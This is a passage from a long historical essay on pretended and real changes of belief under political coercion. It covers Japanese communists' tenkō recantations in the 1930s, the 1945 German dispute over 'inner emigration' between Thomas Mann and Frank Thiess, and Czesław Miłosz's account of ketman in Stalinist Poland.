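In the 1930s, Japanese prosecutors offered communists shorter sentences or freedom if they recanted, and nearly all of those they tried eventually did. The Japanese called this *tenkō*, "change of direction". The word covered both real changes of mind and statements the signer did not believe.

### The Peace Preservation Law and the arrests

Japanese officials feared that communism would spread from Soviet Russia, and in March 1925, just before it gave all adult men the vote, parliament passed the Peace Preservation Law. Anyone who formed or knowingly joined a society that aimed to alter the *kokutai* (roughly "national polity") or reject private property faced up to ten years in prison. *Reconsidering the Passage of the 1925 Peace Preservation Law at its Centennial* (Ward, 2025) shows that ministers gave *kokutai* two meanings. The constitutional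 meaning was that a single unbroken line of emperors ruled Japan. The other came from an imperial message of 1890 that schoolchildren memorised, which described the loyalty and filial piety of subjects as the glory of the *kokutai*. Members of parliament argued at length about the bill's other terms but hardly questioned *kokutai*, because they could not imagine anyone wanting to alter it. The second meaning became important later, because officials could ask for evidence that a communist felt loyal to the emperor, even though leaving the Party was enough to respect his sovereignty.

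Police arrested 8,368 people in 1928 and 1929, mostly in two mass raids, and prosecutors eventually charged 964. Between the raids, the government used an emergency ordinance to introduce the death penalty for leading a society that aimed to alter the *kokutai*. The ordinance also made it a crime to further the aims of such a society without belonging to it, which let the police arrest sympathisers. Arrests rose to 6,124 in 1930, 10,422 in 1931 and 13,938 in 1932. They peaked at 14,623 in 1933, then fell to 3,994 in 1934 and 1,785 in 1935. The sociologist Patricia Steinhoff judges that the state had completely destroyed the communist movement by then. The police went on to use the law against new religious groups, whose members made up 860 of the 2,067 people they arrested in 1936.

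Most of these people never stood trial. According to Justice Ministry figures in Fuke's *「非国民」の憂鬱*, a Japanese study of the converts, the police had arrested about 68,000 people by May 1945 and sent about 18,000 of them to prosecutors, who indicted about 6,600.

### Why prosecutors preferred conversion

The arrests left prosecutors with thousands of detainees. Many were students from middle-class families, whom Japanese prisons had never held in such numbers. The criminal code already allowed a prosecutor to suspend an indictment, or a court to suspend a sentence, if the offender seemed likely to reform. Prosecutors began to use these powers, at first experimentally, on people who renounced communism. Tsai (2020), in a review of Max Ward's *Thought Crime*, singles out the Tokyo prosecutor Hirata Isao, who helped lay the groundwork for this policy. He and his colleagues worried that communists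 would return to the movement after their release, so they compiled files on why each person had turned to communism.

Conversion also suited the offence, because the law punished an intention. A prisoner who served ten years without giving up that intention would be as dangerous on release as before, while a convert was no longer a danger and could help persuade others.

Officials did not apply this reasoning everywhere in the empire. In Korea, which Japan had annexed in 1910, the courts treated the wish for independence as an attempt to alter the *kokutai*, and prosecutors relied mainly on punishment until the late 1930s. When they did discuss converting Koreans, Tsai notes, they expected converts only to recognise the power of the Japanese state, not to recover a Japanese spirit, so compliance in Kelman's sense was nearly enough.

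### How officials obtained a recantation

The Special Higher Police, Japan's political police, usually held prisoners first. They tortured suspects for information and sometimes just to punish them. In February 1933 they arrested the novelist Kobayashi Takiji, a Party member, and tortured him to death the same day. Other communists knew of his death when their own interrogations began.

In prison, chaplains took over the main responsibility for conversion. *From Marxism to Religion* (Lyons, 2019) describes their programme from their own records. Almost all of them were priests of the Shin Buddhist sects, to which the state had given a monopoly on prison chaplaincy. A Justice Ministry conference in October 1931 instructed them not to scorn the sense of justice that had drawn these young people to communism. The conference attributed the young people's mistake to ignorance, and the remedy was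 to turn the prisoners' attention from "social evils" to "human evil". A prisoner who had blamed poverty on capitalism was to look for the fault in human nature, beginning with himself.

The prisoners lived in solitary confinement. Guards took them to the chapel, where they had to clasp their hands before images of Amida Buddha and listen to sermons. In private talks, a chaplain asked each prisoner how he had come to his ideas and what his arrest had done to his family. The chaplain also assigned books on the Japanese spirit, Buddhism, self-cultivation and anti-Marxist economics, along with the published recantations of former communists. Prisoners read the same few books over and over. In Japan the police were harsh and the chaplains offered sympathy, whereas in Korea the same Chinese interrogators alternated between harshness and kindness.

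Finally, the prisoner wrote a detailed statement of his change of thought and had to convince the chaplain that he meant it. The chaplains regarded Marxists as confused "religious seekers" and expected a real convert to lose his faith, fall into anxiety, repent and find peace in Buddhism. The statements they praised and circulated told this story. Like the thought summaries at Chinese revolutionary universities, these statements showed later writers what to imitate, which helped anyone who wanted to feign conversion.

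The chaplains circulated Kojima Yuki's account, among others. As a student in Tokyo, she read a story about a destitute young widow who stole to feed her child, which led her to Marx and then into the Party. She gave up Party secrets under interrogation and felt she had betrayed her comrades. Then her mother sent her a parcel of clean clothes. Over the following months she came to feel guilty toward her mother instead of the Party, and a chaplain taught her to see the Buddha's mercy as a mother's love extended to everyone. She concluded that "fighting over material goods is utter foolishness", and after her release she stayed out of politics.

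Kojima's account follows the chaplains' pattern so closely that it is weak evidence of what she believed. But the details she had least reason to invent, such as her shame at talking, suggest that she had already lost her place in one community and badly needed another. Steinhoff, as Tsai summarises her, argues that most conversions were more personal than intellectual and came from a wish to return to family, nation or native religion. That is plausible for Kojima. However, the chaplains pressed these same attachments on prisoners and then judged their statements, so a statement that dwells on family may reflect the writer's motives or only what the writer had learned to say.

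### The statement of June 1933

On 10 June 1933, the authorities released a joint statement by Sano Manabu and Nabeyama Sadachika, two Communist Party leaders serving life sentences. The two men renounced the Party and its obedience to Moscow, supported the army, and proposed to build socialism within Japan alone. They also declared that the imperial institution expressed something unique in Japanese culture. The press reprinted the statement, and officials circulated it to every imprisoned communist. By the end of July, 548 other inmates had recanted. The state later reduced the two leaders' sentences to fifteen years.

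According to Tsai, Sano and Nabeyama presented their recantation as the result of an intellectual exercise, and the newspapers, not the two men, called it *tenkō* and described it as a demonstration of loyalty to the emperor. The political scientist Germaine Hoston argues that many converts were trying to reconcile Marxism's claim to apply to all countries with the Japanese state's claim to be unlike any other. Sano and Nabeyama's statement offered other prisoners what Hinkle and Wolff, writing of Soviet interrogation, called a "way out". A communist could sign something similar and tell himself that he was still a socialist who had corrected Moscow's mistakes.

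Police had been torturing communists for years without results on this scale, so torture alone is unlikely to explain the speed of the collapse. The leaders' example must account for a good deal of it. One prisoner wrote that he lost his faith in Marxism and fell into despair after reading their statement. But the judicial policy of excusing people who converted began only in late 1932, so prisoners encountered the reward for recanting and the leaders' example within months of each other. It is hard to say how many of the 548 would have signed for either reason alone.

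In April 1942, still in prison, Sano described a further change. Under the chaplains' direction he had spent years rereading Chinese and Japanese classics and Buddhist and Shinto texts to "purify his heart". He now wrote that everything had to begin with repentance for the evil in humanity, that self-love was the root of that evil, and that he had been reborn as "a pure Japanese". In 1933 he had argued about politics, but the new essay barely mentioned it, which is what the chaplains had wanted all along. Lyons points out that by then Sano had endured torture, malnutrition, isolation and years of indoctrination. He was also still a prisoner writing for people who could affect his release, so the essay cannot settle how much he believed.

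The evidence about Nabeyama is better because he lived until 1979. Hofmann (2019), in *What's Left of the Right*, uses Nabeyama's private papers to show that after the war he offered his knowledge of communism to the police, the armed forces and business circles, and helped to shape the anti-communist movement. By then recanting no longer brought a reprieve, and a man who had only pretended could have returned to the Party. Nabeyama's anti-communism was useful to him, which gave him some reason to keep it up, but three decades of it are hard to explain as pretence.

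### Disguised conversion

Some converts said they had never changed their minds and had recanted only to get out (*gisō tenkō*, or "disguised conversion"). Hardly anyone could safely have said this before 1945, because the police might have arrested them again. Most of these claims therefore came after the war, when former communists who had recanted carried a stigma on the left and had an obvious reason to say they had been pretending.

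There is independent reason to think many recantations were false, though. Hayashida Shigeo, a left-wing Buddhist writer who refused to recant, watched others recant and thought they were mainly after "worldly benefits", such as better treatment and early release. His refusal gave him a motive to think poorly of them, but the benefits were real, and in many cases a signed statement was enough to earn parole. *Tenkō* meant both a change of belief and the act of declaring one, and some of the declarations were fabrications. According to Lee's *Research on Japanese Tenkō Novels by Proletarian Writers*, officials who suspected this had to act as if they did not, because the policy made sense only if a written confession showed what its author thought.

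*From conversion to complexity* (Baas, 2023) cites a 1943 Justice Ministry record that classes all but 37 of about 2,440 prosecuted communists as converted. This rate, above 98 per cent, probably reflects the officials' need to accept recantations more than the prisoners' beliefs. The wartime government did not fully trust the conversions either. A 1936 law had already placed converts under supervision, and a 1941 revision allowed the authorities to detain people who showed no sign of converting even after they had finished their sentences.

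Tsuboi (2020), in *転向を語ること*, studies published testimonies collected by Kobayashi Morito, a former communist who converted under a Buddhist chaplain and later headed a society for released prisoners. The converts claimed to have returned to the traditional family and to the emperor, but Tsuboi finds contradictions and conflicts in how they had accepted conversion. Such contradictions might indicate pretence, but they would also be expected from someone who had only partly changed.

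Many recantations were openly partial. The economist Kawakami Hajime, a former professor in Kyoto, announced from prison in July 1933 that he was giving up practical work for the movement but still believed in Marxism. The authorities did not accept this as a full conversion, and he stayed in prison until 1937. His case shows why others did not admit to the beliefs they still held.

A successful pretence also had consequences for other people. After Japan invaded China in 1937, officials expected converts to prove themselves by supporting the war. A communist who had feigned loyalty so that he could later work against the empire could end up helping its war effort, because refusing would have shown that he had lied.

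### What the writers made of it

Left-wing writers produced a genre of fiction about recantation. Censorship kept them from saying plainly that a conversion was false, so they tended to leave the question open. In Shimaki Kensaku's "Leprosy" (1934), guards carry the sick prisoner Ōta out after the authorities commute his sentence. As *Shimaki Kensaku*, an essay on the story's English translation, notes, the reader never learns for certain whether he converted.

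Murayama Tomoyoshi, who had himself recanted, published "White Night" in the same year. Its hero comes home from prison after recanting, and his wife tells him she has had an affair with a comrade who is still in prison and has not given in. The hero is moved by their love and worries that he is in its way. Lee notes that the wife's confession may be untrue, and takes this as Murayama's hint that the confessions in court were no more reliable. Lee's reading is ingenious, but the hero's respect for the man in prison is more direct evidence of what Murayama still admired.

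Nakano Shigeharu, a poet and novelist, left prison in 1934 after admitting that he had been a Party member and promising to give up political activity. Although he kept much of his politics, he treated the promise as a real defeat rather than a trick. In a 1935 essay he wrote that he and the other writers who had recanted had betrayed people's trust and could never undo it, and that they could only examine in their writing how it had happened. If they lost heart, he said, they would begin to fear that the murdered Kobayashi Takiji might come back to life, and would end up on the side of his killers. He also attacked the government's use of Shin priests to win over communists.

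In "The House in the Village", a story from the same year, Nakano gives the strongest case against himself to the hero's father, an old farmer who had expected to get back only his son's bones. The father says that by recanting, the son has turned everything he wrote before into a lie, and that he should put down his pen and work the land. The son replies that he understands but would like to go on writing. Nakano gives the son no better argument. Other people had risked their lives partly because of what the son had written, and his private opinions did not excuse his recantation to them.

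### Those who refused

The police arrested Tokuda Kyūichi and Shiga Yoshio in 1928, and both refused to recant for more than seventeen years. When their sentences ended, the state kept them in preventive detention until the Occupation authorities freed them in October 1945. According to Time, they tapped messages to each other through the wall between their cells, as the Hanoi prisoners later did, so each knew from the other's example that refusal was possible.

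Police arrested Miyamoto Kenji, a literary critic and member of the Party's central committee, in December 1933, half a year after the Sano and Nabeyama statement. He refused to answer their questions, and in 1944 a court gave him a life sentence. He too was released in October 1945, and he later led the Party for decades.

By the ministry's count, such people were a tiny minority. Their example does not show that anyone could have done the same. The police killed some prisoners who held out, and others died of disease in prison. The survivors may also have differed from the rest in health, family obligations, or how the police treated them.

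### The argument after 1945

The Occupation abolished the Peace Preservation Law in October 1945, and the Communist Party operated legally for the first time. Many people who had recanted came back to Marxism, some more fervently than before, and people called this a "second *tenkō*". Returning to the Party proves little about what they had believed in the meantime, because a man who had been pretending since 1933 would have returned, but so would one who had sincerely supported the empire until it lost the war.

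The leaders who came out of prison had great authority because they had never given in, and the Party tended to judge everyone else against them. By that standard, recantation was a betrayal, and the best a convert could do was admit it. *The Tyranny of Tiny Decisions*, a chapter on the failure of the Japanese left, describes the Party as a main source of calls to bring war criminals to justice. Those calls raised an awkward question about the left's own record. In the mid-1950s, the critic Yoshimoto Takaaki and his ally Takei Teruo accused progressive writers of hiding what they had written in support of the war. *Le différend*, a French study, traces Yoshimoto's ideas about *tenkō* to that dispute. In 1956, the political theorist Maruyama Masao argued that the Party's own leaders, though brave as individuals, also bore some responsibility because the Party had failed to stop fascism and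 war.

Yoshimoto went further in his essay *On Tenkō* (1958), arguing that force was not the main cause. He thought intellectuals had recanted because they had "failed to grasp the structure of modern Japanese society" and were cut off from ordinary people, so they had no answer when they seriously confronted tradition in the form of the family, the village or the emperor. He thought even heroes like Miyamoto, who refused to recant, had committed a kind of *tenkō*, because they held out by clinging to an imported doctrine that they never tested against Japanese life. He thought more highly of Nakano, whose protagonist had at least listened to his father.

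Yoshimoto's argument explains why Sano and Nabeyama gave way on the emperor and the nation in particular, and it fits the sudden collapse of 1933 better than torture alone does. But his treatment of the refusers makes the word "tenkō" so broad that it no longer distinguishes a man who signed from one who spent twelve years in prison for not signing. He also underestimates the role of state coercion, since people who had never been close to the masses kept their Marxism until the police arrested them.

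The philosopher Tsurumi Shunsuke and his research group, the Science of Thought, took a third position in the three volumes of *Tenkō* (1959–62). They defined tenkō as a change in thought that occurs under compulsion by the authorities. This definition carries no blame, and it allowed them to compare liberals and nationalists with communists, and Japan with Stalin's Russia and Mao's China. Some of Tsurumi's students saw the same compulsion in the pressure on them to conform either to the Party or to a company career. Fuke (2020), in *転向に生きる苦悩*, a study of Kobayashi Morito, attributes the urgency of the whole debate to the war. Its participants were determined to prevent anything like the war from happening again, and they had to ask why the opposition had given up.

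Under Tsurumi's definition, a person who only pretended to recant did not commit *tenkō*, because his thought had not changed. For the Party, he had, since he had signed a statement and others had seen him sign. Ward's work on the institutions suggests a reason why this disagreement lasted. He argues that the postwar critics turned *tenkō* into a general idea about Japanese intellectuals and neglected the offices and rituals that had produced it. Prosecutors had first used the *kokutai* to define a crime and then, in the 1930s, to measure how far a prisoner had become a loyal subject again. They judged this by the signed statement, which counted the same whether or not the prisoner believed it.

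## Inner emigration under Nazism and the dispute of 1945

Nazi officials seldom asked writers for anything as explicit as the signed recantation that Japanese prosecutors wanted from each communist they held. A non-Jewish novelist could keep publishing if he registered with the authorities and avoided certain subjects, so he might get through twelve years of Nazi rule without professing a belief he did not hold. After the war, some who had done this said they had withdrawn inwardly from the regime, which they called "inner emigration". Thomas Mann, the most famous of the writers who had left Germany, thought their books were worse than worthless.

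### What publishing required

In 1933 Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, founded the Reich Chamber of Literature. From 1934, Bannasch explains in *Literatur der Inneren Emigration*, authors had to register with the chamber and prove "Aryan" descent to publish in Germany. The rule shut out Jewish writers whatever their opinions. Officials also drove out non-Jewish writers they disliked. They labelled Irmgard Keun's novels "anti-German asphalt literature", meaning rootless big-city writing, and her career stopped soon after it had started. Oskar Maria Graf had better prospects because his stories about country people suited the new policy. After the book burnings of May 1933, he published an open letter headed "Burn me!", which made it impossible for him to live in Germany.

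Some writers did much more than registration required. In October 1933, 88 of them publicly pledged loyalty to Hitler, according to *Criticism, Complaint, and Controversy*, an essay on the dispute of 1945. The poet Gottfried Benn courted the new government in the spring of 1933. When it disappointed him, he joined the army and called this an aristocratic form of emigration. A few people wrote without publishing. Hermann Kasack kept diaries, and Albrecht Haushofer wrote sonnets in a Berlin prison before the SS shot him in April 1945.

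Frank Thiess, who later made the term "inner emigration" famous, was somewhere in the middle. Two of his novels were burned in 1933, but he went on publishing and had his greatest success in 1936 with *Tsushima*, a novel about a naval war. Donahue notes in *"Coming to Terms" with the German Past* that a bold writer could exploit the gaps between the powers of different offices, at considerable risk.

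A writer who registered and kept quiet was dissimulating, and one who signed the pledge without meaning it was simulating. Several writers later claimed to have done something harder by telling the truth in print in a way that only their intended readers would notice.

### Books with a hidden meaning

Werner Bergengruen's novel *Der Großtyrann und das Gericht* ("The Great Tyrant and the Court"), published in 1935, takes place in a small Italian state during the Renaissance. The ruler orders his chief of security to find a murderer within days or lose his life. Fear spreads through the city, and people lie, forge evidence and accuse the dead. The ruler committed the murder himself and has been testing his subjects. A reader who hated the regime could see in this what terror does to decent people. But the ruler is also wise and impressive, and he repents at the end. The Nazi Party's newspaper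 is often said to have praised the book as the Führer novel of the Renaissance.

In Ernst Jünger's *On the Marble Cliffs* (1939), two brothers, once members of a warlike order, have retired to study plants above a peaceful coastal country. The Head Forester, a lord from the woods inland, ruins the country through gangs and the fear they spread. While looking for a rare orchid, the brothers find a clearing with a skull nailed above a barn door, where his men torture and flay their victims.

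Anyone who had heard about the camps could recognise that clearing. The Head Forester was harder to identify, since he might be Hitler, Stalin, or Hermann Göring, who ran Germany's forests and hunting. A loyal reader could take the novel as a warning against Bolshevism. The brothers decide to resist with the mind alone, join the fighting late, and escape by sea. An opponent of the regime could find in the novel confirmation of his disgust and a rather flattering picture of what he was probably already doing, but not much encouragement to do anything else.

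Jünger wrote in a letter that he did not count himself among the inner emigrants or the practitioners of "covert writing", because he had shown himself "to everyone who could read". He added that his archive held hundreds of documents about the trouble the book had caused him. Bannasch points out that an author whose text had made everything clear would not need the archive. Literary historians still disagree so sharply that some reference works treat the novel as the model of inner emigration and others leave Jünger out.

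The evidence is better for a hymn by Jochen Klepper, a Protestant writer with a Jewish wife. German congregations still sing "Die Nacht ist vorgedrungen" ("The night is far gone"). Its first verse says that day is near and praises the morning star. Klepper had to submit it to the office of Alfred Rosenberg, the Party's chief ideologist. The office's files show that its readers took the hymn as a protest against life in a darkened world, where light could come only from God and not from an earthly Führer. Unlike an author explaining his own work after 1945, these censors had no reason to exaggerate the writer's courage. Still, a churchgoer could sing the hymn every Advent without noticing any protest.

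*Nonconformist Writing in Nazi Germany* (2015) describes such "camouflaged texts" as meant to encourage and console "sensitized readers". That seems about right. The texts could reassure doubting readers that they were not alone, but they could hardly create doubt, because the camouflage that got a book past the censor also hid its meaning from other readers. Camouflage did not protect Klepper at home. His diaries record his efforts to satisfy the authorities without betraying his faith, and their demands extended to his marriage. On 11 December 1942 he, his wife and his stepdaughter killed themselves.

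### The exchange of 1945

In the spring of 1945 Mann, then living in California, read reports from the liberated concentration camps and wrote an essay for German newspapers. He argued that the crimes disgraced everything German, including himself, and were not the work of a few criminals.

Walter von Molo, who had headed the literature section of the Prussian Academy of Arts before 1933, replied in an open letter published on 4 August. He begged Mann to come home "like a good doctor" and look into the faces of the suffering. He wrote that the German people, at their core, had nothing in common with the crimes, and he called Germany a "great concentration camp" that soon held only guards and the people they guarded. Von Molo's name was among the 88 on the loyalty pledge of 1933.

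Thiess followed on 18 August with the article "Inner Emigration". He claimed that Hitler had never conquered the "inner space" of the writers who opposed him. He said he had always known that, if he survived, he would gain more knowledge and experience than by watching the German tragedy "from the boxes and stalls of abroad". He thought it had been harder to keep one's character in Germany than to send the nation messages from overseas. He added that an exile who campaigned against Hitler put his relatives at risk unless he could take them with him. He ended by saying that those who stayed expected no reward, and warned that exiles who came back too late might no longer understand their mother's language.

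Weinberg (2020), in *Die 'Große Kontroverse' wiedergelesen*, dates Mann's answer to 28 September, when a shortened version appeared in a German-language paper in New York. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in Munich printed the full text on 9 October. Mann addressed his reply to von Molo, and Bannasch says Mann had not yet seen Thiess's article. Because the reply still seems to answer Thiess's main charges, she concludes that von Molo's more polite letter had already contained them.

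Mann described the "heart asthma of exile", meaning the shock of losing his country, the passport troubles and the hotel rooms. He conceded that those who stayed had later gone through much worse. But they had sworn loyalty to Hitler and "carried on culture" under Goebbels, and he thought that doing so while everyone knew what was happening was to "decorate the crime". If the whole educated class had gone on strike or left the country together, he wrote, things might have turned out differently. People remembered his claim that any book that could be printed in Germany between 1933 and 1945 had "a smell of blood and shame" and that all of them should be pulped. The letter closed with hopes for Germany's future, which few of his critics seem to have noticed.

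Most of the response was furious. In January 1946 a young poet wrote in a Westphalian newspaper that the Germans could make peace with the whole world but not with Thomas Mann, who knew nothing of suffering. Mann defended himself in a New Year's Eve broadcast, speaking with heavy sarcasm about the 70 million people who had been unable to do anything. Thiess replied on the radio, where he claimed to hear a terrible new hatred of Germany in Mann's broadcast and thought it might be best if Mann stayed away. Mann eventually returned to Europe but settled in Switzerland.

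Thiess's account of his own past proved unreliable. He had said he coined "inner emigration" in 1933, when he wrote to Hans Hinkel, who helped run the Reich Chamber of Culture, to protest against the book burnings. The letter exists, but it is dated 1 December 1934, a year and a half after the burnings. Thiess blamed his memory for the mistake. Mann had already used the term in his diary in November 1933.

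The letter's contents are more damaging than its date. Thiess told Hinkel that he had turned down a chance to emigrate because a German poet needed German soil. Since he could not now fight for his rights with dignity, he wrote, he was being forced into an inner emigration that he considered far harder than the outer kind. He was therefore already ranking himself above the exiles in 1934, in a letter to a Nazi official. He was also complaining openly about his treatment, which took some courage but was hardly concealment. Wolf (2003), in *Frank Thiess und der Nationalsozialismus*, finds that his works wavered between criticising Nazism and affirming it. *Inneres Exil und innere Emigration* (2018), an article on Thiess's friendship with the exiled novelist Hermann Broch, is kinder to him and portrays both men as rejecting the extremism of right and left.

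### Staying and publishing

Thiess defended staying in Germany and publishing there as if they were the same decision. Fear for relatives, lack of money and attachment to the language are good reasons to stay. In October 1945 a woman wrote to Mann asking how people without fame or money could have left, if even he had had trouble with passports. But none of these reasons required anyone to publish novels. Mann's sentence about pulping was about printed books, and he did believe that a person could emigrate inwardly. The narrator of his *Doctor Faustus* (1947) is a schoolteacher who gives up his post because he cannot reconcile it with his convictions, and who fears that his Nazi sons will denounce him. Bannasch considers him the prototype of the inner emigrant. She notes that if only unpublished work counts, very little literature of inner emigration remains.

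The obvious objection is that a professional writer who stops publishing has no income. Mann was also badly placed to press the point, because two volumes of his novel *Joseph and His Brothers* had appeared in Nazi Germany, as Thiess and others gleefully pointed out. Mann was abroad by then, but he put off an open break with the regime until 1936, partly so that his books could still reach German readers.

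Defenders also argued that the writers who stayed had kept a culture alive. The stage designer Emil Preetorius, whom Mann had attacked for working at the Bayreuth opera festival, told him that art and politics were separate spheres. Mann countered with Beethoven's *Fidelio*, an opera about the rescue of a political prisoner, which German companies kept performing beautifully under the Nazis. He thought it a scandal that the Nazis had no need to ban it. In 1948 the writer Alfred Andersch called it absurd to say that those who stayed had propped up the system just by staying, and claimed that they had helped to hollow it out in years of small battles with the propaganda. He had no way to measure this effect, since the same performance of *Fidelio* could console one member of the audience and assure another that nothing much was wrong in Germany, and nobody recorded how many people reacted in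 each way.

Thiess also argued that those who stayed understood Germany better. Benn had made a similar argument in May 1933, when he supported the new government. He told the exile Klaus Mann, Thomas Mann's son, that he could discuss Germany only with people who had lived through events inside the country. A supporter of the regime could therefore use the argument as easily as an opponent, so having stayed in Germany does not show which of the two a person was.

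### Opposition claimed afterwards

After the war, a reputation for inner opposition was an advantage. West German school readers in the 1950s drew mainly on writers who had stayed, and even in 1965 they included strikingly little by exiles. Benn received the country's leading literary prize in 1951 and the Federal Cross of Merit in 1953. In *Brief an eine junge Deutsche*, Hesse (1946) complained about Germans who now counted themselves among the resistance and looked down on exiles like Mann. He praised its addressee, the young writer Luise Rinser, as one of the few exceptions. Rinser had been in prison at the end of the war, but she had published verse praising Hitler in the 1930s. Critics later charged that ketman, the concealed dissent Miłosz described in Stalinist Poland, was likewise an alibi.

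In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Germany in 1933, made a harsher point about people who had held posts under the Nazis, sometimes high ones, and later said they had always been "inwardly opposed". She argued that to keep such opposition secret, they had to look more like Nazis than ordinary Nazis did. Her example was Otto Bradfisch, who had commanded a mobile unit that killed at least 15,000 people and told a German court that he had inwardly opposed what he was doing. Arendt remarked that perhaps he had needed the deaths as an alibi in the eyes of true Nazis.

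Bradfisch was almost certainly lying, but the argument does not depend on that. A convinced Nazi could be lazy or grumble because he had nothing to hide, but a secret opponent in the same office had to show zeal, and the more dangerous his opinions, the more he had to show. The Japanese communists who had to support the war to prove their conversions were in the same position. Arendt concluded that the only way to live in the Third Reich without acting as a Nazi was to stay out of public life altogether, which some people did.

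Her argument fits officials better than novelists. Nobody expected a writer of historical fiction to show zeal every day, and he could fall silent more easily than a policeman. The argument may fit von Molo's signature on the pledge, though it is impossible to tell from a signature whether he was hiding his real views or simply joining in.

### How scholars sort the cases

For nearly thirty years after the dispute, critics mostly argued about whether the exiles or the people who stayed had been right. In the 1970s the literary scholar Reinhold Grimm proposed placing each writer on a scale from active opposition to passive resistance. Hans Dieter Schäfer added a category of "non-fascist" literature, which neither served the regime nor attacked it. This category helps classify the many love stories and nature poems that their authors were tempted to relabel as resistance.

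Others have tried to leave the author's character out of the analysis. Erwin Rotermund wanted to drop "inner emigration" and study techniques of covert writing, such as deliberate breaches of clarity or of the expected style. His method can show that a passage is odd, but it works less well when the hidden message was vague to begin with. Bannasch thinks each text has to be checked against the records of how it was written, approved and received. Klepper's hymn passes that check, which is possible because the censors' files and his diaries have survived.

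Evidence from before 1945 is the most useful, because nobody yet needed to excuse their conduct under the Nazis. In 1943 and 1944 the exiled playwright Carl Zuckmayer wrote a secret report for the American authorities on leading figures in German cultural life, which was published in 2002. Although they had stayed in Germany, he judged them individually and with a good deal of sympathy. *Nonconformist Writing in Nazi Germany* treats his report as proof that they cannot be divided simply into opponents and collaborators.

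Jewish writers who remained do not fit on the scale, because "emigration" suggests a choice and they had already lost the right to publish. Victor Klemperer, a scholar of Jewish descent, recorded his life in Dresden in diaries that Germans first read in 1995. The authorities moved him and his wife into a "Jews' House" and put him to forced labour. Donahue counts this as inner emigration too, though much more severe than anything "Aryan" writers endured. Klemperer did turn inward, but he had no "Aryan" certificate to show the chamber and nothing to gain by pretending to comply.

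## Ketman, or concealed dissent in Stalinist Poland

Writers in Nazi Germany could often keep publishing if they avoided certain subjects, but the Polish authorities made socialist realism the official literary style in 1949 and expected writers to support the new order in their work. The poet Czesław Miłosz had served that order as a cultural attaché in the United States and Paris without joining the Party. After he defected to France in February 1951, he tried to explain to Western readers why so many intellectuals who disliked the system worked for it. Part of his answer was *ketman*, his term for pretending in public to believe while hiding a private conviction. He presented the idea at a conference in Alsace that September, and it became the most widely discussed part of his book *The Captive Mind* (1953).

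### From taqiyya to ketman

The word *ketman* comes from the Arabic *kitmān*, "concealment". Muslim jurists more often call the practice *taqiyya*, which originally meant "fear" or "caution". They base it partly on Quran 16:106, which threatens anyone who rejects God after believing in him but exempts a person "forced while his heart is still at peace in belief". Commentators connect the verse with 'Ammār ibn Yāsir, an early follower of Muhammad. Pagans in Mecca captured him and his parents, ordered them to worship idols, and killed his parents when they refused. 'Ammār obeyed and later confessed to Muhammad, who asked what he had felt in his heart. When 'Ammār said that he had been at ease in his faith, Muhammad told him to do the same if it happened again. In a similar story, a rival prophet demanded recognition from two captured Muslims. One pretended to be deaf and was killed, and the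 other gave in. Muhammad approved of both.

Most schools of Islamic law allow concealment under threat, as Mikanowski explains, but for the Twelver Shi'a, now the largest Shi'a branch, it could become a duty. They were a persecuted minority under the early caliphs, and their first rules on concealment resembled those of an underground movement. Believers were told not to preach to strangers, expose one another, or reveal the identity of the imam, their leader, because a believer who openly declared his faith could endanger everyone who shared it. Shi'a jurists disagreed about how far the duty extended, and they considered it temporary. In the 1960s Ayatollah Khomeini ruled that believers could not use it as an excuse for doing nothing against tyrants.

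Miłosz knew almost none of this. His only source was an 1865 book by Arthur de Gobineau, a French diplomat in Tehran better known for his racial theories. Miłosz's friend Józef Czapski had found a copy by chance in a Tehran bookshop in 1942. Gobineau did not connect the practice with Shi'ism, and he seems not to have known that the caliphs had once persecuted the Shi'a. His examples came from small sects and from Christians in eastern Anatolia who went to the mosque on Fridays and also heard mass, apparently sincere about both. He claimed that every religious group in Persia concealed something and enjoyed doing so, because a believer who deceives a powerful man feels superior to him. "Kitman ennobles him who practices it," he wrote. Gobineau's Persians saw their deception as a secret victory, whereas 'Ammār had worried about what he did to save his life. Miłosz adopted Gobineau's psychology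 but thought the victories were mostly hollow.

Christian writers had been much harder on religious disguise. In two tracts of 1543 and 1544, John Calvin attacked French Protestants who kept up an outward Catholicism. He called them Nicodemites, after the Pharisee Nicodemus, who would visit Jesus only at night. He said that some were clergymen who wanted lucrative posts, others courted noble ladies or turned Christianity into a philosophy, and the rest were merchants and ordinary people who feared persecution. He did not accept that they might be acting on principle. In 1970 the historian Carlo Ginzburg claimed to have found such a principle in a collection of biblical passages published in 1527 by Otto Brunfels. Ginzburg read Brunfels as holding that a true Christian could take part in any ceremony without harming his soul. Carlos Eire replied in 1979 that Brunfels had said very little about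 simulation and had also condemned lying. Eire concluded that Nicodemism was an attitude that different people adopted under persecution, and never a movement.

Calvin made almost exactly the same charges of fear, opportunism and weak conviction that Miłosz's critics later made against ketman. Eire's objection to Ginzburg is also relevant to ketman, because people may hide their beliefs in similar ways without having anything else in common.

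### The seven varieties

Miłosz described seven kinds of ketman. In each, a person hides one conviction and gives the regime something in return.

A man who practises national ketman praises Soviet achievements in public but privately considers the Russians barbarians. He accepts socialism and objects only to the Soviet version. This opinion was dangerous because since 1949 Eastern European courts had been hanging communists for supposed links with Tito.

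Practitioners of the ketman of revolutionary purity, which Miłosz thought was mostly found in the Soviet Union, hide their belief that Stalin betrayed the revolution. They think events would have gone better if Lenin had lived or Trotsky had won. They accept the revolution and the destruction it has already caused, and for the time being they accept Stalin too.

A person who practises aesthetic ketman cannot bear socialist realism, though he may approve of its political message. He hides his taste for Western art and withdraws into work where officials interfere less, such as translating classics, editing old authors or writing for children. The state therefore gets a well-educated translator in place of any work of his own he might have written. Miłosz himself had told a friend that he planned to hide from socialist realism by translating Shakespeare.

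Professional ketman is the most sympathetic of the seven forms, and probably the most common outside the arts. *Double Identity in Czesław Miłosz's The Captive Mind* (Rechlewicz, 2022) quotes the passage in which someone practicing it compares himself to a crustacean clinging to a rock on the sea floor while storms and ships pass overhead. A scientist presents papers that follow the party line at congresses but uses sound methods in his laboratory. A scholar praises Stalinism in the introduction to his book and does honest work in the remaining chapters. Both hide their indifference to the doctrine. In return, they let the Party use their names and reputations, which help make the doctrine respectable to people who cannot judge the science.

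The sceptic rejects the whole doctrine but obeys completely, so he both hides and concedes the most. He may think the Soviet Union will win, and he takes a rather perverse pleasure in watching what the pressure does to other people. Miłosz thought this came close to cynicism.

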